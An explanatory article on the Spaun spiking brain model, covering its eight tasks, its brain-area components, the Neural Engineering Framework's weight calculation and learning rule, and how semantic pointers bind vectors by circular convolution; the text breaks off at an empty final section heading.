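# Spaun, the Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network: how one spiking model performs many cognitive tasks, and what that shows about general cognition

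## What Spaun is and what it was built to explain

Spaun, short for Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network, is a computer simulation of a brain. Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo built it from about 2.5 million simulated nerve cells and published it in *Science* in November 2012. It has one eye, which takes in small images of digits and other characters, and one jointed arm, which draws its answers. It performs eight tasks, including copying a digit, repeating a list, adding by counting and working out the rule behind a pattern. Nobody alters the network between tasks. The group wanted to explain how the activity of brain cells produces behaviour, and above all how a single brain can switch quickly between very different kinds of work.

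In *Building a Behaving Brain*, a chapter for general readers, Eliasmith uses a run of the list task as his example. The eye receives images of the letter A and then the digit 3, which together are the code for memorising a list. The digits 4, 3, 2 and 6 follow one at a time, between two markers that open and close the list. After a final question mark, the arm writes 4 3 2 6. At the model's usual pace, the nine images take 2.7 seconds of simulated time.

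The network first compresses each image into a vector (an ordered set of numbers) that describes its visual features. It then replaces this vector with one that represents the number itself, so a slanted 4 and an upright 4 produce the same vector. It tags this vector with its position in the list and adds the result to a memory that holds the whole list. When the question mark appears, the network retrieves the items from memory in order and converts each into a motor command, then into torques at the joints of the arm. All these vectors exist as patterns of activity across groups of neurons, and the simulation doesn't store them separately as numbers.

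### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical current from other cells and, once enough has built up, sends a brief pulse, or spike, along a fibre. A neuron's spikes are much alike, so the information is in their number and timing. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, which modellers represent as a number, the connection weight. What a network does depends largely on its weights.

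Spaun uses one of the simplest neuron models that still produces spikes, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Bekolay, Stewart and colleagues, in the poster *Spaun*, give its equation:

dV/dt = −(V − JR) / RC

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, J the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and C its capacity to store charge. Without input the voltage leaks to zero, and under a steady current it climbs towards JR. When it reaches a threshold, the cell emits a spike, the voltage resets, and the cell stays silent for a moment before it can charge again. So a current too weak to bring JR up to the threshold produces no spikes, while stronger currents produce more frequent spikes. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* sets RC to 20 milliseconds and the silent period to 2 milliseconds in its supplement, and gives each neuron a top firing rate chosen at random between 100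 and 200 spikes a second.

A spike that arrives at a simulated synapse causes a current that fades at a rate that depends on the chemistry. The decay time is 10 milliseconds for AMPA receptors, 50 for NMDA receptors, 8 for GABA, which inhibits, and 10 for dopamine, which steers learning in Spaun. The group took all four values from laboratory measurements. Eliasmith counts them as four neurotransmitters out of the tens or hundreds in a real brain, though AMPA and NMDA receptors both respond to the same one, glutamate.

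Spaun omits much of the brain's biology. It models each neuron as a point, without a real neuron's branches or the hundreds of distinct currents that flow through its membrane. Real synapses fail much of the time and release varying amounts of transmitter, but the group added no such noise to the simulation. The model also has no glial cells, the brain's other large family of cells. *Waterloo researchers build giant brain* (2012), a University of Waterloo press release, credits the model with capturing "biological details of each neuron", which is fair only if those details are roughly the equation and the four time constants above. Eliasmith calls the level of detail a practical compromise between simplicity and function.

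### The gap between activity and behaviour

By 2012 other teams had simulated far more neurons than Spaun contains, or simulated them in far more detail. Eliasmith and colleagues (2012) begin *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* with these simulations. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland had simulated about a million neurons with realistic wiring and spatial structure. IBM's Cognitive Computation Project had reached a billion, which admirers called the scale of a cat's brain, and another simulation reportedly had 100 billion, about the number in a human brain. IBM's team later announced a simulation with 500 billion. Spaun has 2.5 million neurons, about one for every 40,000 in a human brain.

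What the big simulations lacked was anything to do. They produced spikes in enormous quantities, but they "do not remember, see, move, or learn", as Eliasmith writes in his chapter. That leaves a neuroscientist with little to check. Most of what we know about human thinking comes from behaviour: how often people forget the fourth item of a list, how long they take to count to five. A simulation that performs no task yields no error rates and no reaction times, and Eliasmith (2014), in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, gives this as the reason why the IBM and Human Brain Project models are so hard to compare with the evidence. (Whether modellers should start from function or from biological detail is still in dispute.)

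Eliasmith and colleagues write in *Science* that no earlier *large-scale spiking* model had shown how its activity connects to a variety of specific behaviours, which is a narrower claim than the headlines made. Smaller models, several from the same laboratory, had each handled a single task. Eliasmith concedes that ordinary AI programs could also do most of Spaun's tasks. The paper presents Spaun mainly as an account of coordination, rather than of list memory or digit recognition. The aim is to explain how one set of parts with fixed wiring can serve one purpose now and another a second later.

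Spaun's breadth also has a methodological purpose. A model with many adjustable numbers can match almost any single experiment if its builders tune it for that experiment. Eliasmith responds that Spaun's settings stay the same across all eight tasks, and that the group set at least one of them, the rate at which working memory fades, from human experiments outside the eight. This makes overfitting harder but does not rule it out, since the same people chose both the tasks and the model's parts.

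### Eight tasks and one protocol

Every input to Spaun is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, shown for 150 milliseconds and followed by a blank of the same length. The blank lets the model tell two 7s in a row from one 7 shown for longer. An image shown for less than 150 milliseconds does not enter working memory, and the group notes that people have a similar lower limit. The rhythm does not have to be strict, and longer gaps cause only the expected fading of memory.

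Spaun's vocabulary has sixteen characters: the ten digits, the letters A, P and K, two square brackets and the question mark. An A followed by a digit from 0 to 7 specifies the task. Brackets group the items, and the question mark signals that a response is due. The only output is the movement of the arm, which is simulated with mass, length and inertia. The eye does not move, so the experimenter controls what it sees. The examples below come from the supplement and omit the task code from the input.

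| Code | Task | Example input | Typical drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy drawing | [ 4 ? | 4, in the style of the original |
| A1 | Image recognition | [ 3 ? | 3, in Spaun's default hand |
| A2 | Reinforcement learning | ? 1 ? 0 ? 0 … | 0 0 1 |
| A3 | Serial working memory | [3 2 4 3 5] ? | 3 2 4 3 5 |
| A4 | Counting | [3] [2] ? | 5 |
| A5 | Question answering | [4 3 8 6] [P] [4] ? | 6 |
| A6 | Rapid variable creation | [3312] [12] [3392] [92] [3362] [62] [3342] ? | 4 2 |
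| A7 | Fluid reasoning | [4] [3] [2] [8] [7] [6] [4] [3] ? | 2 |

Copy drawing and image recognition both begin with a handwritten digit that Spaun was not trained on. In copy drawing the arm must reproduce the quirks of the handwriting, while in image recognition it must ignore them. In the reinforcement learning task, Spaun picks one of three options by drawing 0, 1 or 2, as if choosing between slot machines. The next digit it sees is 1 if the choice is rewarded and 0 if not. The odds change over time, so a choice that was often rewarded earlier may stop being rewarded.

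In question answering, the cue P means the model must give the digit at a given position in a list, so [P] [4] after 4 3 8 6 yields 6. The cue K means it must give the position of a given digit, so [K] [4] after the same list yields 1. Counting is the only task in which the model does most of the work without new input. Given a starting number of 3 and 2 steps to count, it goes from 3 to 4 to 5 internally and draws only the 5.

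The last two tasks require Spaun to find a rule. In rapid variable creation, each example pairs a longer string with a shorter one (3312 with 12, 3392 with 92), and Spaun has to identify which part carries over and apply the rule to a new string. Fluid reasoning follows the form of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test in which people complete a grid of patterns. Spaun gets digits instead of drawn shapes, such as 4 3 2, then 8 7 6, then 4 3 and a gap.

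If Spaun cannot find an answer, it draws a dash. In one run in the supplement, the input was 4 2 5 3 4 2 and Spaun drew 4 2 5 – 4 2, having lost the fourth item. The group also tested it with invalid input. When it received four task codes in a row before any usable input, it carried out the last task correctly. When it was asked about position zero of a list, which does not exist, it drew nothing and went on normally to the next task.

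According to the *Science* paper, one model performs all eight tasks "without modification", meaning that no one rewires the network, reloads it or adjusts a setting between tasks. The task code arrives through the eye like any other image and changes what the network does with the images after it. Connection weights change only in the reinforcement learning task, where the model changes them itself. But the group did write the rules for every task into the network beforehand. *Spaun*, an earlier conference paper by Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012), describes them as a fixed set of if-then rules, such as one that sends the contents of working memory to the motor system when a question mark appears during task 1. Spaun cannot learn a completely new task, which the *Science* paper lists among the model's limitations.

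### The parts and the brain areas they stand for

The network consists of three compression hierarchies, five subsystems and one mechanism for selecting actions, none of which is specific to a single task. A compression hierarchy is a chain of stages that compresses a large vector into a smaller one, or expands it again. The visual hierarchy reduces an image to 50 numbers, the motor hierarchy expands a brief command into the movement of an arm, and the working memory packs a list into a single vector. The group calls the compressed vectors semantic pointers. Like a pointer in a computer program, a semantic pointer is a short stand-in for a larger body of data, but it also preserves some of the similarity between the things it stands for, so similar images get similar vectors. The five subsystems process information between seeing and drawing. The action selector is modeled on the basal ganglia,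 a group of structures deep in the brain, and controls which parts of the network pass information to which others.

| Part of Spaun | Its job | Brain areas |
|---|---|---|
| Visual hierarchy | Compresses the image | Visual areas V1, V2 and V4; inferior temporal cortex |
| Information encoding | Turns visual features into a concept | Anterior inferior temporal cortex |
| Working memory | Holds lists, the current task and interim results | Posterior parietal and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
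| Transformation calculation | Works out the relation between stored items | Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex |
| Reward evaluation | Registers whether a choice paid off | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Information decoding | Extracts single items from memory | Medial prefrontal cortex |
| Motor processing | Times the output | Premotor cortex |
| Motor hierarchy | Expands a command into movement | Supplementary motor area; primary motor cortex |
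| Action selection | Picks the next step | Basal ganglia |
| Routing | Passes the selection on to the cortex | Thalamus |

By Eliasmith's count, this covers about twenty of the roughly one thousand areas that anatomists distinguish, and each simulated area does only part of what its biological counterpart does. The evidence for the entries in the right-hand column also varies in strength. The group copied the known anatomy of the basal ganglia in some detail, including two kinds of cell in the striatum (the structure's input stage) with different dopamine receptors and different targets. The match is much looser for information decoding, which the supplement places in the medial prefrontal cortex because the function lies between memory and movement and would be expected in roughly that area.

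### From a method to a model

Spaun grew out of about a decade of work. In 2003 Eliasmith and Charles Anderson published the book *Neural Engineering*, which set out the Neural Engineering Framework, a method for calculating the connection weights that a group of spiking neurons needs to represent a vector or compute something from it. The laboratory then used the method to build separate models, each with one ability. Between 2010 and 2012 it published spiking models of list memory, action selection in the basal ganglia, learning from reward, and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and Raven's matrices.

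In their conference paper, Stewart and colleagues combined several of these into one network of 2,341,212 neurons and reported six tasks. Reward learning already worked, but they left out the results for lack of space. They say that the basic components were not new and that the advance was having them all in one model. The *Science* paper, received in May 2012 and published on 30 November, describes a version with 2.5 million neurons and eight tasks. The journal printed a correction two issues later. Eliasmith's book *How to Build a Brain*, which appeared at about the same time, explains the Semantic Pointer Architecture, the general theory behind the model.

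The group released the model's code with the paper, for use in its simulation software, Nengo. The university described Spaun as "the world's largest simulation of a functioning brain", and Eliasmith (2023), in the talk *How to build a brain*, made much the same claim for the enlarged successor, Spaun 2.0. Both claims depend on the word "functioning" or "functional", since IBM's simulations already had hundreds of times more neurons when the first Spaun appeared.

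## How spiking neurons carry and transform vectors

Spaun has 2.5 million neurons and about 60 billion connections, or some 24,000 per neuron, according to Stewart and Eliasmith (2014) in *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits*. That is too many weights to choose by hand. Outside the visual system, Spaun's developers calculated them with the Neural Engineering Framework (NEF) instead of training the network to find them. The modeller specifies the neurons, the vectors they should represent and the function they should compute, and the NEF solves for the weights. Stewart (2012), in *The Neural Engineering Framework*, describes the method as a neural compiler, after the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor.

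### Encoding a vector in spikes

Every neuron in a group has an encoder, the direction in vector space to which it responds most strongly. The idea comes from recordings of motor neurons, which fire fastest when the animal moves in one direction. Researchers have described cells in the visual, auditory and head-direction systems in the same way. The NEF extends the description to all vectors, including ones unrelated to physical space, such as Spaun's vector for the number 4.

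The activity of neuron i when the group represents the vector x is

aᵢ(x) = Gᵢ[αᵢ (eᵢ · x) + Jᵢ]

The dot product eᵢ · x measures how well x lines up with the encoder eᵢ. It is large when the two point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The gain αᵢ converts this match into an electrical current, and Jᵢ is a constant background current that keeps some neurons firing even without input. Gᵢ stands for the neuron, which turns the total current into spikes.

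For the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, G follows from the voltage equation in the previous section. Once the current is strong enough to lift the voltage past the threshold, the firing rate is

rate = 1 / (t_ref − RC ln(1 − V_th / JR))

where V_th is the threshold and t_ref the silent period after a spike. With Spaun's settings, a current that would carry the voltage to twice the threshold gives about 63 spikes a second, and three times the threshold gives about 99. The group draws the encoders at random from all directions. It also varies the gains and background currents, so that the neurons start firing at different points and reach different top rates.

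### Decoding, and an example with two neurons

To read the vector back, the NEF gives each neuron a decoder dᵢ and adds up the decoders, each multiplied by its neuron's activity:

x̂ = Σ aᵢ(x) dᵢ

The result x̂ is an estimate of x. The best decoders are those that make the squared error as small as possible over the whole range of vectors the group might have to represent:

E = ½ ∫ [x − Σ aᵢ(x) dᵢ]² dx

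This is ordinary least-squares regression, with the neurons' activities as the predictors. For Spaun, the group used at most 5,000 sample vectors to solve for each set of decoders.

Two idealised neurons are enough to show how this works. Let x be a single number between −1 and 1. The first neuron has encoder 1 and fires in proportion to x when x is positive, so a₁ = max(0, x). The second has encoder −1 and responds to negative values, so a₂ = max(0, −x). Decoders of 1 and −1 recover x exactly:

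| x | a₁ | a₂ | Decoders (1, −1) | Decoders (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column contains the absolute value of x. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the decoders differ. To compute any function f(x), the modeller replaces x with f(x) in the error formula and solves for new decoders. One group of neurons can therefore send x to one part of the brain and a function of x to another at the same time.

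No part of the network ever works out x̂ as a number. The modeller multiplies the decoders of the sending group by the gains and encoders of the receiving group, which gives one weight for each pair of neurons:

ωᵢⱼ = αⱼ (eⱼ · dᵢ)

Here i is the sending neuron and j the receiving one. Suppose the pair above connects to a second, identical pair, with gains of 1. To pass on the absolute value, both senders connect to the first receiver with a weight of 1 and to the second with a weight of −1. When x is −0.5, only the second sender is active. It sends a current of 0.5 to the first receiver, which fires, and −0.5 to the second, which stays silent. The second pair now represents 0.5. To apply a linear transformation as well, such as a rotation, the modeller multiplies the decoders by the transformation's matrix, which requires no extra neurons.

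The example is also biologically unrealistic. To copy x unchanged, the first sender must excite one receiver with a weight of 1 and inhibit the other with a weight of −1, but most real neurons only excite or only inhibit. Nengo Bio, a later extension of the software, deals with this by labelling each sending neuron as excitatory or inhibitory and solving for weights that respect the label, as its developer explains in the forum thread *Need to download excitatory only weights in nengo bio*.

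### Why the groups have to be large

The two neurons cannot compute a curved function accurately. For x², least squares gives both a decoder of 0.75, so their answer is 0.75 where it should be 1. Adding two neurons that start to fire at 0.5 and −0.5 reduces the largest error from 0.25 to about 0.05, because the slope of the group's answer can now change at those points. Duplicates of the first two neurons would not reduce the error. This is why Spaun's neurons have such varied properties.

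Duplicate neurons do reduce the effect of noise. If each neuron's activity fluctuates independently with variance σ², the estimate of x from two neurons has variance 2σ². With a hundred copies of each neuron and decoders a hundred times smaller, the variance is 0.02σ², so the typical error is a tenth of what it was. The typical error from noise halves when the number of neurons quadruples. MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011), in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, account for noise when calculating the decoders by adding ½σ² Σ dᵢ² to the error. This term keeps the decoders small, because large decoders amplify noise. Their 40-neuron model of a fish's eye-control circuit represents eye position with an average error of 0.134 degrees over a range of 100 degrees.

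Spaun's simulation adds no random noise, but the spikes make the signal uneven. A neuron that fires 100 times a second sends a spike every 10 milliseconds, and at an AMPA synapse the current from one spike has faded by nearly two thirds by the time the next arrives. The summed current from many neurons that fire at different moments is much smoother.

The number of values in the vector matters even more. MacNeil and Eliasmith note that, for a fixed level of error, the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten neurons were enough for one value, two values would take a hundred and three would take a thousand. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in December 2012, the laboratory, posting as CNRG_UWaterloo, described the contents of Spaun's memory as points in a 512-dimensional space. A single group could never cover such a space, so modellers who use the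 NEF divide a long vector among many small groups that carry a few values each. The drawback is that a small group can only compute functions of the values it carries, so the same group must carry two numbers before the network can multiply them.

Some functions are much harder for neurons to compute than others. CNRG_UWaterloo described circular convolution, the operation Spaun uses to bind vectors together, as easy and finding the maximum as extremely difficult. The difficulty depends on the function's shape, because decoders can only add up the neurons' own response curves. A varied group of neurons therefore approximates a smooth function well but rounds off a sharp corner. Even the absolute value, which has a corner at zero, is hard for a realistic group. The two-neuron example avoids this problem only because both neurons start firing exactly at zero.

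It also helps if each neuron responds to a mixture of inputs. The simplest artificial networks have trouble with the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. According to CNRG_UWaterloo, about 100 neurons compute it easily when each responds to its own combination of the two inputs.

### Feedback, memory and other dynamics

So far each group only responds to what arrives from outside, and its activity dies away when the input stops. A group that also connects to itself can hold on to a value. The current from a spike fades with the time constant of the synapse, τ, so the value that a group represents follows

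τ dx/dt = −x + (incoming value)

If the feedback connection returns exactly x, the two terms on the right cancel, so x stays constant and the group acts as a memory. If another group adds an input τu, then dx/dt = u, and the group becomes an integrator, adding up u over time. For any system of the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where A and B are matrices, the feedback connection has to supply x + τAx and the input connection τBu. For example, if A pushes a two-dimensional vector at right angles to its current direction, the vector moves in a circle and the group becomes an oscillator. The modeller calculates these feedback weights the same way as all the other weights.

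Small errors in the feedback degrade such a memory. If the feedback returns only 99% of x, the value decays with a time constant of 100τ, and if it returns 101%, the value grows until the neurons reach their limits. Synapses with a longer time constant slow this drift. With the 10 milliseconds of an AMPA receptor, a 1% shortfall erases most of the memory within a second or two. With the 50 milliseconds of an NMDA receptor, the memory lasts five times as long. Spaun uses NMDA synapses for its feedback connections and AMPA synapses for most others.

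### Calculated weights and the case against them

Arnold Trehub, whose book *The Cognitive Brain* (1991) presents a rival model, objected to this method soon after Spaun appeared. In a 2012 comment on the blog Conscious Entities, also posted on The Brains Blog, he points out that least-squares optimisation sets Spaun's weights and that the model has no biologically plausible mechanism for setting them. He considers this "a serious flaw" because the pattern of weights is critical to what a brain can do. His own model has fewer neurons and includes an equation by which its synapses learn. A participant in the online discussion *New WBE implementation* similarly complained that the researchers wrote an algorithm for each task and solved for weights to carry it out, which makes the simulated brain "a very slow programmable computer".

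Eliasmith and his co-authors acknowledge in the supplement to the *Science* paper that the optimisation "is not biologically plausible on its own". It replaces the learning used in most other neural networks. CNRG_UWaterloo said on Reddit that only the visual system had been trained, on about 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and that no existing technique could train a model of Spaun's size in a reasonable time. Calculating the weights took several orders of magnitude less computation.

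How much this matters depends on what Spaun is supposed to explain. The model fails to explain how an adult brain acquires its abilities, and the *Science* paper says that the model has little to contribute on development from birth. It could still be right about how a mature brain works, even if real brains acquire their weights differently. But because the NEF can implement a very wide range of functions, showing that neurons can run the group's algorithms is weak evidence that a brain does run them. The supplement treats Spaun's structure as a separate hypothesis, which the NEF does not address. *Nengo* (Bekolay, Bergstra and colleagues, 2014), published two years after Spaun, said that the framework had not yet gathered significant empirical support, partly because it was difficult to build large models with it.

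### A rule that learns the weights

The group's reply to the charge of implausibility is that a biologically plausible rule could learn the same weights. The *Science* paper cites MacNeil and Eliasmith for this rule. They derive it from the error formula above. To reduce the error, each decoder should change in proportion to the error E, meaning the correct vector minus the estimate, and to the activity of its neuron:

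Δdᵢ = κ E aᵢ

The constant κ sets the speed of learning. In the two-neuron example, suppose the first decoder is 0.5 when it should be 1, and x is 0.4. The estimate is 0.2, so the error is also 0.2. With κ at 1, the first decoder rises by 0.2 × 0.4, to 0.58. The second neuron is silent, so its decoder stays the same.

Real synapses have weights and no separate decoders, so MacNeil and Eliasmith multiply both sides by the gain and encoder of the receiving neuron:

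Δωᵢⱼ = κ αⱼ (eⱼ · E) aᵢ

Everything in this formula is available at the synapse. The activity aᵢ arrives as spikes from the sending neuron, and αⱼ (eⱼ · E) is the current that the error signal produces in the receiving neuron. The connection weight doesn't change when the error is zero.

They tested the rule on the circuit that keeps the eyes still. In goldfish, about 40 neurons receive eye velocity commands, add them up into a position and hold it between movements. This circuit is an integrator like those described above, and earlier work had found that its feedback must be accurate to within about 1%. The model uses corrective saccades as its error signal. These are the small, quick eye movements that follow when the gaze has missed or slipped off its target. They already reach the circuit as velocity commands, and they show which way the estimate is wrong. Earlier rules had needed a direct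 signal of how far the image had slipped on the retina, which this circuit does not seem to receive.

Each condition used 30 randomly generated networks, and the rule ran for 20 minutes of simulated time. The time constant in the table measures how slowly the eye drifts from the position it should hold, so a longer one is better.

| Network | Average error | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated weights | 0.129° | 41.4 s |
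| Calculated weights disturbed by 30% noise | 2.156° | 10.6 s |
| Disturbed weights after learning | 0.671° | 98.7 s |
| Disturbed weights after learning, with a further 5% noise throughout | 1.120° | 41.4 s |
| Calculated weights after learning, without noise | 0.183° | 122 s |

In live goldfish, the time constant ranges from 29 to 95 seconds, with a mean of 66. The learned networks hold the eye at least as steadily as the calculated ones, although their average error is larger. MacNeil and Eliasmith's explanation is that the calculation assumes neurons fire at smooth, steady rates, while the learning rule works with the network's actual spiking behavior. So the weights calculated as optimal with the NEF are not the best ones for a spiking network.

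The rule also reproduces a failure seen in goldfish. Researchers had moved a fish's surroundings in step with its eyes, so that it saw slip where there was none, and its eye control became unstable or sluggish depending on the direction. The simulated circuit failed in the same two ways. Its time constants fell to about 15 and 11 seconds, compared with 4.3 and 7.7 in fish that had at least an hour of this treatment. Researchers could not have predicted these failures with a method that only calculates the ideal weights.

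However, the test does not fully answer Trehub, because every network that learned had started from the calculated weights, sometimes with noise added or a neuron removed. MacNeil and Eliasmith say that the rule will not tune a completely random network under heavy continuous noise, and that the calculation is important for bringing the network close enough to be fine-tuned. They have shown that a brain could maintain and repair such weights, but not that it could build them from nothing. When they applied the rule to networks that hold 7- and 14-dimensional vectors, with 100 neurons per dimension, stability improved but stayed far below that of the eye circuit.

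### Where the error signals would come from

The rule also needs a signal that gives the size and direction of each group of neurons' error. The eye circuit has a plausible candidate, though MacNeil and Eliasmith leave open how neurons would tell corrective saccades from intended ones. Their model counts every movement slower than 200 degrees per second as corrective. For the 7- and 14-dimensional networks, they assumed that a suitable signal existed. According to the supplement to the *Science* paper, a brain could learn every element of Spaun, but it "remains a significant challenge" to determine how error signals could be generated and targeted for such a complex structure. The supplement adds that learning may become very demanding as the number of dimensions grows, and that a real brain has to learn while the whole system is running, which is a different problem from learning the parts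 one at a time.

Other ways of training spiking networks have not removed the difficulty. Pham, D'Angiulli and colleagues (2023), in *From Brain Models to Robotic Embodied Cognition*, report that most learning models for such networks build on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. This rule needs no error signal, but it gives the modeller no direct way to specify the function that a group of neurons should compute. Engineers can instead train an ordinary artificial network and convert its weights, or replace the abrupt spike with a smooth curve during training so that standard deep-learning methods work. Pham and colleagues report that researchers are actively developing such techniques for applications where fidelity to biology may not be a priority.

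Theorists are still working out how the eye circuit is tuned. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* considers a process in which visual error signals travel to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps correct movements. The cerebellum learns first, and the eye circuit is tuned afterwards. If this is correct, the error signal for even this small group of neurons depends on a second brain structure, which Spaun lacks. MacNeil and Eliasmith propose an experiment on working memory. If the brain tunes its memory circuits with an error signal like the one for the eyes, carefully distorted stimuli should be able to mistune a person's working memory.

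## How symbols and structures become vectors

The Neural Engineering Framework works for any vector, so it does not specify what Spaun's vectors should mean or how the network could build a list or a sentence out of them. To address both questions, Eliasmith proposed the Semantic Pointer Architecture (SPA), whose basic unit is the semantic pointer.

### What a semantic pointer is

A semantic pointer is a compressed vector that stands for richer information. Eliasmith and his co-authors allow it to be made from one or more vectors, and it has no more dimensions than its sources. A computer program follows a pointer to look up the full data. Spaun instead runs the compression backwards, which recovers much of the original information but not all of it.

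The pointer is called "semantic" because the compression preserves some similarity. The Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience's *Cognitive Modelling*, a set of slides from Eliasmith's laboratory, distinguishes this surface meaning from deep meaning. The network can detect that two images are alike by comparing their pointers, but it has to expand a pointer to recover the details of an image.

The SPA compares two vectors by taking their dot product. It usually scales its vectors to length 1, so the dot product is 1 for identical vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For two random vectors with D dimensions, it is close to zero, typically about 1/√D in size, which is 0.04 for 512 dimensions. A modeller can therefore use thousands of random vectors as separate symbols with very little overlap.

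### Adding and binding

Nengo's *Introduction to the Semantic Pointer Architecture* gives the hypothesis behind the SPA, which is that semantic pointers carry part of a meaning and can combine into the structures that complex cognition needs. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, which is called superposition. DOG + CHASE + BOY is a single vector that is clearly similar to each of its three parts, but it is the same vector whether the dog chases the boy or the boy chases the dog.

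To keep the two apart, the network first binds each word to its role. Binding turns two vectors into a third that has the same number of dimensions and normally resembles neither. The SPA uses circular convolution for this, written ⊛. If C = A ⊛ B, then

cᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ b₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎

The elements run from 0 to D − 1, and the index i − j wraps round, so −1 means D − 1, −2 means D − 2, and so on. Four dimensions are enough for an example. Let A = (0, 3, 0, −1) and B = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Then

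c₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₃ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₁ = 0 − 1.5 + 0 − 0.5 = −2

c₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ = 0 + 1.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1

c₂ = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀ + a₃b₃ = 0 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2

c₃ = a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀ = 0 + 1.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1

So C = (−2, 1, 2, 1). When all three vectors are scaled to length 1, the dot product of C with A is 0.2, and with B it is 0.

To undo the binding, the network convolves C with an approximate inverse of one of the parts. The inverse keeps the first element in place and reverses the order of the rest, so B⁺ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The same four sums for C ⊛ B⁺ give (0, 3, 0, −1), which is exactly A. Recovering B with A⁺ is less accurate, since C ⊛ A⁺ is (2, 8, 2, −8), which has a similarity to B of 0.86 instead of 1.

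The difference arises because B is a unitary vector and A is not. Binding with a unitary vector never changes the length of the other vector, and the reordered version of a unitary vector is its exact inverse. For most other vectors, the reordered version only approximates the inverse.

Circular convolution looks expensive for neurons, since the formula multiplies every element of A by every element of B. With 512 dimensions that would be 262,144 products. The Fourier transform offers a shortcut, because after this transform the network only has to multiply matching elements:

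C = F⁻¹(FA · FB)

F is a fixed matrix, so the connection weights can apply it without extra neurons. Small groups of neurons each multiply one pair of numbers. In *Biological cognition*, a draft chapter for his book, Eliasmith allows about 100 neurons per dimension for this step, so the binding network grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, D.

The sentence about the dog now becomes

P = VERB ⊛ CHASE + AGENT ⊛ DOG + THEME ⊛ BOY

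where the theme is whoever the action happens to. If the network convolves P with AGENT⁺, the middle term turns into something close to DOG. The other two terms turn into vectors that resemble nothing in the vocabulary, so they act as noise.

A clean-up memory must turn the result into a clean DOG before the network can use it again. For every word in the vocabulary, the memory has a few neurons whose encoders equal that word's vector, and they fire only when the input is similar enough to that vector. Eliasmith estimates that ten neurons per word would suffice, or 600,000 for an adult's vocabulary of 60,000 words. These would occupy about 3.5 square millimetres of cortex.

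### How Spaun builds its numbers

Spaun's number vectors come from two random unitary vectors, BASE and ADDONE:

ONE = BASE

TWO = ONE ⊛ ADDONE

THREE = TWO ⊛ ADDONE

and so on. Binding any number to ADDONE produces the next one, so Spaun can count from 3 to 5 by applying the same operation twice. Binding to the inverse of ADDONE counts down. Because the vectors are unitary, they keep the same length however often the model repeats the step.

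This construction gives the digits an order. The network can compare two digits by unbinding one from the other. THREE ⊛ TWO⁺ and EIGHT ⊛ SEVEN⁺ both give ADDONE, so "one more than" is itself a vector, which Spaun can find in one place and apply in another. Its rule-finding tasks depend on this. If each digit had an unrelated random vector, the step from 2 to 3 would have nothing in common with the step from 7 to 8, and the group would have had to give the model a table of successors.

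However, the order does not show up as similarity between the vectors, so ONE is no closer to TWO than to NINE. The dot product of ONE and TWO equals the first element of ADDONE, which is typically about 0.04 in size if the vectors have 512 dimensions. The number vectors fit the definition of a semantic pointer poorly, since BASE and ADDONE are random and compress nothing. Unlike the vectors that Spaun's visual system produces, which are semantic in the full sense, the number vectors have meaning only through their relations to one another.

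### How much fits into one vector

Suppose a memory contains k bound pairs, added together and scaled back to length 1. The pairs are nearly unrelated, so their sum has a length of about √k, and the scaling shrinks each pair to about 1/√k of its original length. When the network unbinds one role, the result has a dot product of about 1/√k with the wanted item. The remaining pairs add noise that behaves like a random vector, so the result's dot product with an unrelated vocabulary item is about 1/√D in size, however many pairs the memory contains.

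Spaun appears to use D = 512. The supplement to the *Science* paper does not give the number, but the laboratory described the memory as 512-dimensional on Reddit, and the example command in xchoo's *Spaun2.0*, the code for the successor model, uses the same value. With 512 dimensions and five items in the list, the wanted item scores about 0.45 and an unrelated one about 0.04. The table shows how this margin shrinks as the list grows and how much it depends on D.

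| Items stored | Score of the wanted item | Ratio to a typical wrong score, D = 64 | Ratio to a typical wrong score, D = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

By this arithmetic, Spaun should almost never lose a digit from a short list. With six items, the right digit scores 0.41, about nine times the score of a typical wrong one. Yet Spaun drew a dash for the fourth digit of 4 2 5 3 4 2, so interference between ideal vectors cannot fully explain its mistakes. Eliasmith and his co-authors list other causes, including fluctuations in neural activity and imperfect decoders. Spaun's memory also fades with time, which contributes heavily to its errors with lists.

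The size of the vocabulary matters too, because the more candidates there are, the more likely a wrong one is to score high by chance. Tony Plate, who introduced this use of circular convolution in the 1990s, derived a formula for the number of dimensions needed for a given vocabulary size, number of terms and error rate. Stewart and Eliasmith, in *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, apply his formula to a vocabulary of 50,000 words and find that a vector with 3,500 dimensions can represent a structure of up to 100 terms with 99% accuracy. They add that noisy neurons and non-random word vectors would probably require more dimensions.

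### Making the operations more accurate

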